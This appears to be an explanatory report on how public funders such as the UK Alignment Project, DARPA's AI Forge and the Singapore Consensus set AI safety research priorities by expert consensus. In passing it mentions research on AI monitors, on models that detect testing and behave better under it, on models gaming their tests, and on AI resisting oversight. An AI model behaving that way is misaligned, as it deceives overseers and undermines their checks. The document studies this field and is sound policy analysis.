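# Setting Priorities for Publicly Funded AI Safety Research by Expert Consensus

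## What a consensus priority-setting process is and why public funders use one

A consensus priority-setting process is an organised way for a research community to agree which work public money should support first. Astronomers, planetary scientists, particle physicists and health researchers have used such processes for decades. Governments that fund AI safety research face much the same problem, though they came to it later. They can fund only part of the good work on offer, and the officials who approve the grants are rarely the people best able to judge it.

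The sponsor commissions and pays for the exercise, and usually goes on to fund the research. The convener runs the exercise and chooses its members. A research area is one item on the list that the members discuss, score or rank.

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers test models before companies release them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that also funds research, may check whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. In October 2026 a British minister confirmed that AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon among other new models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Other researchers work on interpretability, tracing the calculations inside a model to learn why it gives the answers it does.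 Others build programs called monitors, which watch an AI agent as it works on a computer and raise an alarm when it does something nobody asked for.

Much of the field divides into alignment and control. Alignment researchers try to design systems that do not attempt harmful actions. Control researchers assume a system might attempt them anyway and look for ways to stop it from succeeding.

### What the process can produce

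A consensus priority-setting process can produce an unranked agenda, a ranked list or a costed programme. People often call all three "priorities", which obscures how differently they constrain a funder's decisions.

An unranked agenda of areas worth funding helps researchers who want to know what to apply for, but it is much less useful to a funder that has half the money it hoped for and must decide what to drop.

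A ranked list puts research areas in order, either directly or by scoring each one. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, produced one for AI safety in 2025 by surveying experts. A funder can use a ranking to decide which area to fund first, but not to work out how many areas the budget will cover, since the top area might need a million pounds or the entire budget.

A costed programme estimates the cost of each item and fits the total to an assumed budget, often with instructions on what to cut if the money falls short. The decadal surveys that the US National Academies run for federal science agencies come closest to this format. A costed programme takes the most work to prepare and, unlike an agenda, can fail because its cost estimates are wrong.

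Suppose a funder has £20 million and the community has named six areas. If the community produces only an agenda, the funder could split the money evenly or give it all to one favourite, and both choices would be consistent with the agenda. A ranking would rule out starting with the sixth area, but the funder would still have to decide whether the first should get £4 million or £15 million. A costed programme might assign £8 million to each of the top two areas and £4 million to the third, with the third to be dropped if the budget falls to £16 million. The funder has less discretion with a ranking than with an agenda, and less still with a costed programme, which is one reason a funder may prefer to commission an agenda.

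### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest effort in this direction has been the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment and control research that opened on 30 July 2025. It shows how a public funder can support research using an unranked agenda, without a formal consensus exercise.

AISI itself drew up the list of research areas in The Alignment Project's agenda. In the introduction, it said it had deliberately picked areas it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates". It grouped the questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that a mathematician or a cognitive scientist could go straight to the relevant part. Some entries were much longer than others, but AISI warned readers not to take length as a sign of importance. The long entries covered what its own teams and collaborators had been working on, notably scalable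 oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check.

So the agenda is not a consensus document in the sense defined above, and if anything it is a bet that the community's average opinion is wrong. The UK AI Security Institute involved outside experts through a seven-member advisory board, which it asked to "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. The members include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, the machine learning professor Zico Kolter, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI control group Redwood Research, as well as researchers from theoretical computer science, psychology and Google DeepMind.

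In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers described a "growing global consensus" that alignment was among the most urgent technical challenges of the time. People who fully agree that the problem matters can still disagree about whether the next million pounds should go to interpretability or to cryptography.

The launch coalition of public, corporate and philanthropic funders put up over £15 million. It included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the research council UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the foundation Schmidt Sciences, and two companies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Amazon also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

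In November 2025 Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, appealed for donors on Bluesky. Irving (2025) wrote that his team had found about 100 very promising applications but was £13–17 million short. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several others then joined the coalition. On 20 February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put total funding at £27 million, for some 60 projects in eight countries. That averages about £450,000 a project. OpenAI's £5.6 million is roughly a fifth of the total.

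The funded work is varied. At the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, one grant pays five researchers for two years to study whether models can detect when someone is testing them (ELLIS Institute, 2026). A model that detects a test may behave better than usual. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to AI oversight. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict.

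### From list to result

Several decisions come between a list of priorities and finished research, and at most of them someone can set the list aside. In fields with large dedicated budgets, the legislature makes one of the early decisions and can fund something else entirely. The Alignment Project went through the following steps.

1. The list. AISI's staff decided what went on it, with guidance from the advisers. They could leave out whatever the wider field favoured, and to some extent that was the point.

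2. The call for proposals. Applicants had to say which research area their idea mostly concerned, but they were free to go beyond the list. In the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, AISI called the fund "open to innovative topics relevant to AI safety". It even pointed researchers to rival lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

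3. The shortlist. AISI's researchers judged short expressions of interest on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether the work would yield something people could use) and the team's capacity to deliver. A proposal had to pass on all five. Fit with the agenda counted mainly under relevance, so a proposal in the middle of a priority area could still fail for being incremental. From more than 800 applications, sent by 466 institutions in 42 countries, 101 made the shortlist, by the count in the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

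4. The award. Each shortlisted team spent some weeks improving its proposal with an AISI researcher, who then took no part in the final assessment. A separate panel made recommendations and a selection board decided. Here the funders had room of their own, because each could also score applications by its own criteria. Canada's contribution, up to $1 million through the research organisation CIFAR, was specifically for Canadian research. Companies that applied could receive venture capital in exchange for shares, where universities and charities received grants.

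5. The work and its result. Once a team signs its funding agreement, the freedom mostly ends. AISI's standard terms provide for monthly payments in arrears, against reports on milestones, and a team that cannot finish faces a formal review that may end the funding or lead to a demand for part of it back. Under the rules in the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, staff check the final report to see whether the team has delivered the agreed outcomes. They measure the project against its contract. Whether the research area as a whole has moved is a separate question, and this check does not answer it.

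The list therefore influenced which proposals were submitted more than which were funded. Proposals on listed topics were more welcome, but they then competed on quality. The Alignment Project let its reviewers judge how much weight to give a proposal's fit with the list. UKRI is trying a more explicit approach. According to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*, from October 2026 it is trialling a weighted scoring method to balance excellence against the strategic aims of each funding call. The same package of changes lets programme directors choose the assessment method that suits their call, so discretion remains.

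### The missing second round

When the government announced the grants in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer. In March, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still stated in *Our priority research areas* that applications would probably reopen in the summer. By mid-August, AISI had replaced this with a notice on the front page of *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI gave no reason, but it did expect to run further academic grant programmes.

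Several of the people who had run the fund left AISI at around the same time. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* in June that researchers from AISI's alignment team were founding a nonprofit with the alignment theory group Timaeus. Irving leads the nonprofit, which was first called Sequent and later renamed Resolution. In his essay *Reflections on AISI*, he gave family reasons for leaving and praised the institute warmly. Neither he nor his co-founders connected their move with the missing round, and the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection. A shortage of money is not an obvious explanation either, at least in the longer run, because in October the government planned an additional £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

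Whatever the cause, the episode points to a weakness in having one team write the agenda. The Alignment Project's list was most detailed in the areas where its authors had worked, and they had planned to make the thinner parts equally detailed in later versions. The people who held much of the knowledge needed for that have now left. A list that a wider community had written and felt responsible for might be easier to keep developing.

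### Why ask the community, and why hesitate

The usual argument for consulting researchers is that they know things officials do not. Irving's career supports a related argument for consulting many of them. He recalled that when he left DeepMind for government, he believed most of the safety research he would want to do fitted better inside AI companies. Two years later he called this "a bad take". If someone with his experience can misjudge the field because of where he works, a funder should want many experts from different workplaces and a method for combining their views.

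Public funders also use a consensus process to make their decisions more legitimate. AISI turned down more than 700 applications, most without individual feedback. A public body that does this needs to show that its choices did not rest on one official's taste or on the wishes of the companies that contributed funding. An open process with known members and a published result at least lets it respond to such accusations, even if rejected applicants dislike the outcome.

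An agreed list of priorities also lets legislators fund a field without refereeing its disputes. A member of parliament who hears from ten researchers with ten favourite projects has little reason to trust any of them, and can easily conclude that researchers do not know what the field needs. The launch of the Alignment Project conveyed urgency but not an agreed order of priorities. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the fund came a week after the White House had called for similar spending, and took it as a further endorsement of the problem's urgency. Urgency may win a budget, but it will not protect the parts of that budget from being traded against each other. An agreed order would help to protect them.

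A drawback of consensus is that it takes time. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from launch to publicly announce its grants, about three months longer than the timetable it gave applicants. Its agenda was already written, so a consensus exercise would have added to that time. The founders of Resolution think that artificial superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and they worry that groups which share ideas only every six months will have very few chances to learn from each other before then. If they are right, a list of priorities that takes two years to agree could be out of date when it is published. People who expect slower progress have less reason to worry about the delay.

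A process that rewards agreement may also be too cautious. An idea that three people love and twenty find odd will tend to lose to one that nobody objects to. AISI avoided this by looking for underrated areas, and Irving has since blamed "a dose of groupthink", among other things, for the narrow range of safety work inside AI companies. He now runs an organisation that is raising money for alternatives to that work, so his view should carry somewhat less weight. The field may also neglect certain areas for good reason, in which case a funder that backs them is ignoring useful advice.

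Self-interest may be the hardest of these concerns to remove by design, because the people who know most about a research area are usually those who want money to work on it. Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, which became one of the fund's largest known contributors. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit among the 60 grant recipients. Neither fact shows that anyone steered a grant. The advisers' stated role was to guide the fund's direction, and AISI undertook to consider conflicts of interest from the first review of proposals onwards. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI said its money did not influence the selection process. But in a field this small, a rule excluding everyone with a stake in the outcome would also exclude most of the expertise.

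## Choosing who runs the process and who takes part

If nearly everyone who understands a field has a stake in it, a sponsor will not find disinterested experts by searching harder, but it can decide how much power each expert gets and when. The sponsor first decides which agencies will pay, which determines whose problems count. It then picks a convener, which could be its own staff, a standing advisory committee or an outside body. The sponsor and convener write down the task before anyone chooses a chair, appoints members, applies conflict-of-interest rules or finds outsiders to review the draft.

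Choices made before the members are selected can matter more than the membership list, which people tend to argue about, because even independent experts cannot recommend something that their written task excludes.

AISI was the sponsor, convener and author of the Alignment Project's agenda. US particle physics has more separation between funder and convener, because its panel, P5, has reported to the funding agencies' advisory committee. Space science has more still. NASA and other agencies pay an outside body, the National Academies, to run the decadal surveys, and the Academies choose who takes part.

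### The decadal survey

In 1964, eight astronomers chaired by Albert Whitford published the first decadal survey, *Ground-Based Astronomy: A Ten-Year Program*. They worked without panels or working groups and argued for more optical and radio telescopes. The next astronomy survey, in 1973, had 23 committee members and nine panels. Planetary scientists and solar physicists copied the format in 2003, and Earth scientists did so in 2007. There had been 11 surveys by 2015, when the National Academies published *The Space Science Decadal Surveys*, a review of the most recent survey in each of the four fields.

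Congress has since made this custom a legal requirement. The NASA Authorization Act of 2008 requires NASA to commission these surveys from the Academies periodically, with independent estimates of what the missions would cost. A 2005 act had already required a progress review halfway through each decade. NASA therefore cannot skip a survey because it expects to dislike the ranking, whereas no similar law protects the AI safety exercises.

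#### The written task

The Academies and the sponsoring agencies negotiate a statement of task, which can take up to a year. In the past they have also consulted leading scientists and the White House's budget and science offices. The chair has no part in the first version, because the Academies cannot appoint a chair until the survey formally begins.

Much of the statement of task concerns scope. The 2011 planetary survey's task excluded searches for planets around other stars because the astronomers were covering those. The 2010 astronomy committee had to make unbuilt projects recommended by earlier surveys compete again for their place. Its task also included the commitment that it "will not uncritically accept estimates provided by activity proponents or the agencies", which provided some of the protection of a conflict-of-interest rule before the committee had any members.

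Changing the task midway can harm both the budget and the schedule, as happened when NASA added a review of the Solar Probe Plus spacecraft to the 2013 survey of solar and space physics. The space scientist Charles Kennel warned more generally that "everybody will get what they asked for, like it or not".

A convener outside the agency can at least object to what the sponsor asks for. NASA's division directors suggested that surveys might rank scientific goals separately from the missions that would pursue them, which would have given the agency more freedom to design the missions. The committee behind the 2015 review considered this idea at NASA's request and with NASA's funding. It concluded that the idea was undesirable and in fact impossible, and the National Academies published that conclusion. Government staff working for those directors might have found it harder to reject the idea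 in writing.

#### Committee and panels

A survey committee has about 20 members and oversees panels of 10 to 15 specialists each. Panel chairs or vice-chairs belong to the committee or advise it. The panels deal mainly with the scientific community, collecting its written proposals and holding public meetings, while the committee deals with the agencies.

This arrangement limits the influence of any one group of enthusiasts. The members of a Mars panel can rank Mars missions, but the survey committee decides whether Mars ranks above the giant planets, and its report is the only official source of recommendations. The National Academies still advise publishing the panel reports too, so that a disappointed specialist can see where the committee departed from the panel's advice and ask why.

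The organisers of the 2010 astronomy survey divided the work further. Five panels identified the most important scientific questions and then disbanded. Four other panels then looked for the best telescopes and missions to answer those questions. Intentionally or not, this made it harder for astronomers to choose questions that suited their favourite telescopes.

The Academies choose committee members from open nominations. For the 2020 astronomy survey they received more than 450 nominations for 20 places, SpaceNews reported in 2019. They look for demographic balance and for people who together cover the whole discipline. They have traditionally preferred senior scientists who lead their own subfield but are active beyond it. Robert Kennicutt, who co-chaired the 2020 survey, also wanted two or three technical experts who were not astrophysicists. One was Wanda Sigur, a former Lockheed Martin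 executive. Thirteen panels supported the committee, which at the usual panel size would have involved another 130 to 195 people.

AI safety is a much younger field, so it would be hard to fill that many seats. The preference for seniority could also cause trouble, because many people with long experience of frontier systems work for an AI company or recently left one.

#### Conflicts of interest and outside review

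The Federal Advisory Committee Act sets a legal minimum for the Academies' committees. Since 1997 it has required the Academies to publish the names and short biographies of the people they intend to appoint and to let the public comment. The Academies must try to keep the membership fairly balanced and to avoid anyone with a relevant conflict of interest. If they judge a conflict unavoidable, they can appoint the person anyway but must disclose the conflict promptly.

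In practice, decadal surveys depend heavily on balancing their members' interests. At the workshop behind the National Research Council's *Decadal Science Strategy Surveys* (2007), scientists and officials tended to accept that a survey panel generally could not be completely independent. They did not much want it to be, and preferred members who cared intensely about the programmes. They thought the best anyone could do was to set vested interests against each other. Some suggested filling part of the committee with experts from outside the discipline, who could look at the committee's conclusions dispassionately.

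Independent reviewers read the committee's draft. They check that the evidence supports the conclusions and that the committee has covered everything in the statement of task and nothing outside it. They are not meant to question the committee's judgement, so a poor but well-documented ranking could pass. For several months around this stage, the committee is not allowed to discuss its main recommendations with the agencies, which keeps sponsors from privately negotiating them. It also means that nobody outside sees the ranking while it can still change. For that reason, Mark Sykes, head of the Planetary Science Institute, told a House hearing in 2019 that he would open the reports to public comment, according to SpaceNews.

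#### What the 2015 review found

The review committee found no widespread dissatisfaction with how the surveys had set priorities. Nobody at its 2012 workshop or in later correspondence called the results arbitrary or attributed them to who happened to be on the survey committee. The agencies had supported the surveys throughout their 50-year history. One workshop participant described a survey as a "sword and shield". Scientists can use it to win approval for the top projects, then to defend them against cancellation and rival groups lobbying for their own.

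This is encouraging, but the Academies were reviewing their own product and NASA was the only sponsor. The workshop's guests were mostly people who had run surveys, commissioned them or used them in Washington. Scientists who moved into other work after their subfield lost out in 2010 were unlikely to be there. In the same review, the National Academies acknowledge "vocal minorities" who think a survey has undervalued their science, and they regard a "fair hearing for all comers" as essential to keeping everyone else's support. The evidence that losers usually accept the result is better than the evidence that the ranking is right. Acceptance is still very useful to a funder that has to defend its choices to a legislature.

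It is slow, however. The statement of task can take a year and the survey itself takes 18 to 24 months, so the whole process can take up to three years.

### AI Forge

The US government's AI Forge programme produced its list much faster and brought in the wider research community last. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, developed it jointly with the National Science Foundation (NSF). The two agencies work closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced AI.

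The White House made the broadest choice. America's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, recommends in one sentence a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness, which is an AI system's ability to keep working properly under attack. Those became the programme's three thrusts, so the question of whether another area deserved the money more was closed before anyone held a workshop.

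In January 2026 eight frontier AI companies met chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, along with other officials. They reached consensus on what became 15 research challenges, five in each thrust. The organisers also drew on conversations with the Action Plan's authors. The challenges appear in DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's guide for universities:

- Interpretability. Researchers are to find the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions, well enough to predict its behaviour. They are to trace failures that emerge only after a long series of interactions, without looking inside the model. Other challenges are to automate explanations while checking that they are true, to follow an AI agent's goals, plans and memory, and to evaluate scientific work by systems that have surpassed human experts.

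- Control. The aims here include models that recognise when they are out of their depth and ask for help, and records of where every component of an AI system came from. DARPA also wants secure sandboxes to contain agents, ways to correct an agent while it is running, and tests that predict how it will behave in real use.

- Adversarial robustness. Researchers are to make systems resilient to poisoned training data and to attackers that learn from each attempt. They are also to protect groups of agents when an enemy has taken over some of them, secure systems that keep learning after deployment, and develop credible measures of robustness.

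"Control" is broader here than in most safety research. It covers building models that reliably do what people intend, which many researchers would call alignment. The list is unranked and doesn't include costs, so the selectors can't use it to decide whether research on sandboxes should come before research on poisoned data.

#### The universities' turn

Universities joined the process on 1 June 2026, when the agencies released the finished list with a request for information, and had three weeks to reply. The request, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), asked about their facilities, past research, defence partnerships and how quickly they could sign a contract. It also asked them to rank the three thrusts by their own interest, but not whether the 15 challenges were the right ones.

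Each university could send only one response, approved by its vice-president for research or someone of similar rank, and DARPA refused submissions from individual faculty. A professor who thought the list had a serious gap would have had to persuade the administration to mention it in an eight-page document written for another purpose. DARPA received nearly 130 responses and took them as evidence of nationwide demand. The responses show that many universities want to take part, but a university can want a grant without agreeing with the list.

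#### How projects win money

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the competition, and a Governing Council makes the choices. GovSignals, which operates the programme's online platform, describes the process in *About AI Forge*.

1. Riverside posts a call to the universities that have joined the forum.

2. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on a single challenge. If two arrive, only the first valid one counts.

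3. The Council reads the abstracts and invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day.

4. The teams present their ideas, and the Council picks the winners.

5. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university for a 12-month project, which AI Forge calls a Project Venture.

6. At the end the team demonstrates its results to the Council.

The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, including labour and overheads but not computing, which teams estimate separately. In June, DARPA had mentioned an upper end of $3 million "or higher".

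Because each university can submit only one abstract, universities do part of the selection themselves. A large university with strong groups in both interpretability and robustness has to choose between them, under its own rules, before the Council sees anything. Researchers there may do better as partners on another university's bid, since partnering does not count against the limit.

GovSignals does not state who sits on the Governing Council. NSF announced that universities, industry and government would together "fund, guide and manage" the projects through the forum, so companies may well have some influence. The published answers for applicants cover foreign nationals and intellectual property in detail, but not conflicts of interest among the selectors. The call goes only to forum members and may contain rules that outsiders cannot see.

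In late August 2026, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions and no active projects. DARPA's programme page still listed no awards in October. That month, a government press release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* put AI Forge at $40 million. If all of that went to projects, it would fund 26 at the first-cycle cap.

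DARPA plans to issue a new call and a revised list of challenges about every six months. The first list came out less than eleven months after the Action Plan, well under half the time a decadal survey can take. Frequent revision also makes a mistake in the first list less harmful. Universities now belong to the forum, so they may have more influence on later lists than they had on the first.

### Whether companies shape the agenda to suit themselves

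AI Forge attracts suspicion because AI companies helped to write a list of problems that taxpayers will pay universities to solve, and the companies can use the results. The project teams are expected to release their work under permissive open-source licences, so anyone can use it, but few organisations are as well placed to do so as the companies that build the largest models.

DARPA's pitch to the companies does little to ease this concern. DARPA offers them more credibility in national security, access to the best university researchers and a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI systems. That infrastructure is the tools and tests that show whether a system is fit to use, so a company that helps shape it also helps decide how customers will judge its products. Universities also had to agree to let company representatives read their responses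 for technical review once the representatives had joined the forum.

DARPA replies that private industry underfunds these challenges because they lack immediate commercial payoff. A company does have less reason to distort a list of problems it does not expect to profit from. But the defence and intelligence agencies at the workshop are potential customers, and they cannot buy a system that fails certification. Research that removes that obstacle is valuable to the seller even if it never becomes a product. DARPA also wants to reduce the risk in these problems so that companies will invest in them later. That is a respectable aim for public research, but it gives the companies a financial interest in which problems come first.

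The list itself provides mixed evidence. A company mainly protecting its reputation would be unlikely to ask for some of these challenges. The sandboxing challenge assumes that an agent may not be trustworthy, and the evaluation challenge assumes that capable models can game their tests. The challenge about tracing failures without access to a model's internals could help outside investigators a great deal, but it would also suit a company that preferred to keep those internals private.

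The most questionable entry concerns systems that keep learning after deployment. DARPA "takes the position" that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to fix the resulting security problems. A group with more academic safety researchers might have left that as an open question. The companies are not clearly to blame, since military agencies have their own reasons to want systems that adapt in the field. It looks more like the invitation list was too narrow to bring in a wide range of opinion.

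A participant with a stake in the outcome can also keep topics off the list, which is much harder to detect. When a group works by consensus, each member has some power to block a topic. If two companies disliked one, the group might drop it in the first hour, and nobody reading the final 15 would know. There is no public evidence that this happened in January 2026, but DARPA's guide does not name the companies or record what the group rejected, so readers cannot check.

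The better argument for including the companies is that they know things nobody else does, such as how their newest models fail and what a monitoring method costs when it runs on millions of conversations. Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge at DARPA, argues that the companies have the scale and the universities have the deep research, and that neither can easily do this work alone. Academics working alone could list many problems that the companies have already solved or that arise only in models no longer in use.

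Staff at AISI and CAISI also test advanced models, and some researchers have worked in both academia and industry, so company researchers are not the only people with this knowledge. A convener can also invite both academics and company researchers. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 research agenda, came out of a meeting that included both groups.

Even where the companies do have unique knowledge, that is a stronger reason to hear them than to let them decide. Space scientists have kept advising and deciding fairly separate. Aerospace firms know far more than most astronomers about building spacecraft, and the survey committees need that knowledge, but the firms do not vote on which missions should fly. The 2020 committee got some of that knowledge by appointing someone who used to run part of an aerospace business. An AI funder could take written evidence from every frontier company and question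 their engineers at length, then set its priorities without them.

### Disclosure, recusal, balance and outside reviewers

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for conflicts of interest. Members state who employs them, what they own and what funding they hope to receive, and readers discount their advice accordingly. RAND and the security company Irregular attached a disclosure statement to their AI security exercise, and AI Forge would lose little by naming its eight companies. But disclosure doesn't change the ranking, and readers may not know how to use the information in a field where almost every member has something to declare.

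Recusal works well for individual grants, and AISI used it in the Alignment Project. It works less well for rankings, because a member can help one area by marking down its rivals. Suppose nine members give interpretability an average of 7.0 out of 10 and control an average of 7.2. A tenth member, who works on interpretability, abstains on that area, as the rules require, and gives control a 3. The average for control drops to about 6.8, and interpretability takes the lead. To prevent this, the convener would have to exclude the tenth member from scoring every area that competes for the same money, which in most exercises means all of them.

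Balance deals with that problem reasonably well if the control researchers take part too, but it does nothing about interests that all the participants share. Every astronomer on a survey would like more money for astronomy, for example. The eight companies at the AI Forge workshop compete fiercely with each other, which may have stopped any one of them from steering the list towards its own products. But they all sell AI and would prefer research that makes it easier to deploy, so adding a ninth company would not have helped. The government officials provided some counterweight, though as buyers they also wanted systems they could use.

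A convener needs outsiders early in the process to counter interests that the specialists share. The Academies' reviewers come in at the end and are told not to second-guess the committee, so they are good at catching unsupported claims but less useful for noticing something the whole committee has overlooked. Outside members who take part from the start can ask why nobody has proposed something. In AI safety, they might be people who certify aircraft software, statisticians, or computer security researchers with no AI funding. They will know less about language models and will sometimes be wrong about what is feasible. Two or three of them on a committee of 20, as in the 2020 astronomy survey, can raise such questions without being able to outvote the specialists.

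A convener can also change who speaks first. If DARPA had asked universities to propose challenges before the January workshop, the companies could still have removed the obsolete ones and added failures that only they had seen. Anyone could then have compared the universities' list with the companies' revision. The delay need not have been long, since nearly 130 universities were willing to answer an eight-page questionnaire in three weeks.

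## Collecting proposals and deciding what goes on the list

A committee's convener can invite proposals through an open call and sort them, as astronomers do, or draft a list from published work and ask people to correct it. The Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, started as a circulated draft. An open call lets anyone put an idea in front of the panel. If a draft omits an idea, someone has to notice and then persuade the drafters to add it.

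### Open calls and panels in astronomy

The 2020 astronomy survey (Astro2020) started with two calls for short papers. Researchers submitted 572 papers on scientific questions in early 2019, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2023). A second call that July brought in 294 more, about proposed projects, other activities and the state of the profession. The papers had thousands of authors, and at least one panel read each.

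The 13 panels had 127 members in total. As in 2010, the science panels worked first. There were six this time, and each had to choose four important questions for the decade and one area with great promise for discovery. Together they reduced 572 papers to 24 questions and six discovery areas.

This quota stopped a subfield from winning extra questions by sending in more papers. In *Astro2020*, a set of slides about the survey, panel member Daniel Holz counted 47 science papers with "gravitational wave" in the abstract, about 8% of the total. A convener can't tell from that count whether it reflects how promising the subject is or just how good the people who study it are at organising themselves.

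Six programme panels then judged which projects could answer those questions. They asked some teams for more detail, including every team that proposed a large flagship, and invited some to present in public. Many of these projects also went through an independent study of their technology, risks and cost. The call for projects came about five months before the science panels presented their questions, so teams could not simply write proposals to match the questions. The programme panels told the steering committee which projects had the most potential but did not rank them.

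By then the committee knew which questions each major project would help answer, how ready the technology was and roughly what it would cost. Most of the work of making the proposals comparable came after the papers had arrived. An AI safety funder that copied the call but not the panels would get several hundred papers with no common format.

The thirteenth panel, on the profession, also held a public listening session at the American Astronomical Society's meeting in January 2020. Sessions like this work well for raising problems such as harassment or poor career prospects, which people may know from experience but are unlikely to write up as a project. They are worse for comparing proposals, because they only include people who could attend, and confident speakers get most of the time.

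According to the National Academies, the whole exercise took about 150 experts more than two years, including several months of pandemic delays.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government hosted the first meeting in April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) began as a consultation draft by an eight-member planning committee. The committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) helped coordinate the writing.

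The committee started from the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI risks. Bengio chairs the report, and 33 governments backed it. The committee added material from 13 other agendas and frameworks, including those of AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants then commented in writing and in person, and the drafters revised the text several times to bring out points of broad agreement. They published it 12 days after the conference.

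The research was divided into three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm would be. Development covers ways to build trustworthy systems. Control covers monitoring systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong.

IMDA convened a second meeting in May 2026 to update the list. Its *International Scientific Exchange 2026* cited more capable models, the expected spread of AI agents, and growing misuse such as scams, cyberattacks and AI-generated sexual content as reasons for the update. The method was much the same, with a draft and several rounds of comment. The steering committee grew to 14 people, including an IMDA official and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

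The updated list came out in July 2026, with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The main change to the list was that societal resilience, which had been one part of control in 2025, became a fourth area. It means preparing society for the failures and misuse that happen despite efforts to prevent them. The organisers argued that the past year's incidents had shown the limits of prevention. Research in this area includes faster ways to patch vulnerable software, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and shared systems for reporting incidents.

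The organisers also called three topics critical in light of the year's events. The first was preventing and withstanding misuse, above all cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and sexual abuse imagery. The second was open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The organisers estimated that these models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Developers can't enforce most safeguards on an open-weight model once it is public, so researchers are looking for protections that survive retraining. The third was AI that resists oversight. Researchers need tests that still work on models that can tell they are being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that companies increasingly use to supervise other AI.

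### What a funder can do with an unranked consensus

The Singapore Consensus has no ranking or costs. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), the scoring exercise by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites the lack of a ranking in this and similar overviews as a reason for producing one.

Calling some topics critical does not narrow the choice much. The work on misuse alone draws on three of the four areas. A note for policymakers lists the most urgent research in seven domains, from cyber misuse to child safety, with several priorities in each. A government could therefore fund almost any technical AI safety project and accurately cite the Consensus in support.

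The remarks about timing are more useful because they help a funder see which work may be urgent, though not how much to spend on it. For example, the contributors thought that better tests for dangerous capabilities might be critical within several months.

Leaving out a ranking probably made agreement much easier. A researcher at Huawei and one at Anthropic can both accept that tamper-resistant models and agent monitoring deserve study without conceding anything. If the organisers had asked which should come first, commercial and national interests would have mattered more. For example, a company that releases its models openly might not want open-weight safety at the top. The organisers acknowledged in 2026 that contributors disagreed about how to prioritise the objectives, so the consensus covers only which objectives belong on the list.

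In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials presented the 2025 list as a shared roadmap and a common language for international collaboration. The drafters also identified "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by sharing results, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. One example is a filter that removes bioweapon instructions from training data. A government planning a joint programme with a rival could sensibly start with these areas. It should not treat the contributors' company affiliations as commitments by those companies, because the 2025 contributors took part as individuals.

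The organisers could give funders more information without losing this agreement. They already assemble over 100 experts, and could ask each one to score the topics anonymously once the text is final. Funders would see where the experts disagreed, and nobody would have to put their name to a ranking that their government or employer disliked.

### How splitting and merging areas changes a ranking

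Before anyone scores a list, someone has to decide where one research area ends and the next begins. This can determine the winner.

Suppose 20 experts each vote for one research area. Interpretability gets 8 votes, evaluations 7 and control 5. The convener then splits interpretability into two entries, one on tracing a model's calculations and one on checking whether the resulting explanations are true, and its supporters divide evenly between them. Evaluations now wins with 7 votes, and the two interpretability entries tie for last with 4 each, although no expert has changed their mind about the research.

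Splitting an entry can have the opposite effect when experts give scores. Suppose they rate evaluations 7 out of 10 and control 6.5, which is the average of an 8 for monitoring and a 5 for sandboxing. If the convener lists monitoring and sandboxing separately, monitoring ranks first. Anyone who knows the scoring method in advance therefore knows whether to argue for one broad entry or several narrow ones.

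How subjects are divided into entries also matters if a funder works down the list from the top, because a popular subject with three entries can take three places. O'Brien and colleagues reported the 15 most promising of 105 areas, and three of those 15 concerned interactions between multiple AI agents. The experts evidently thought well of the subject, but it would have taken only one place if the survey had treated it as a single area.

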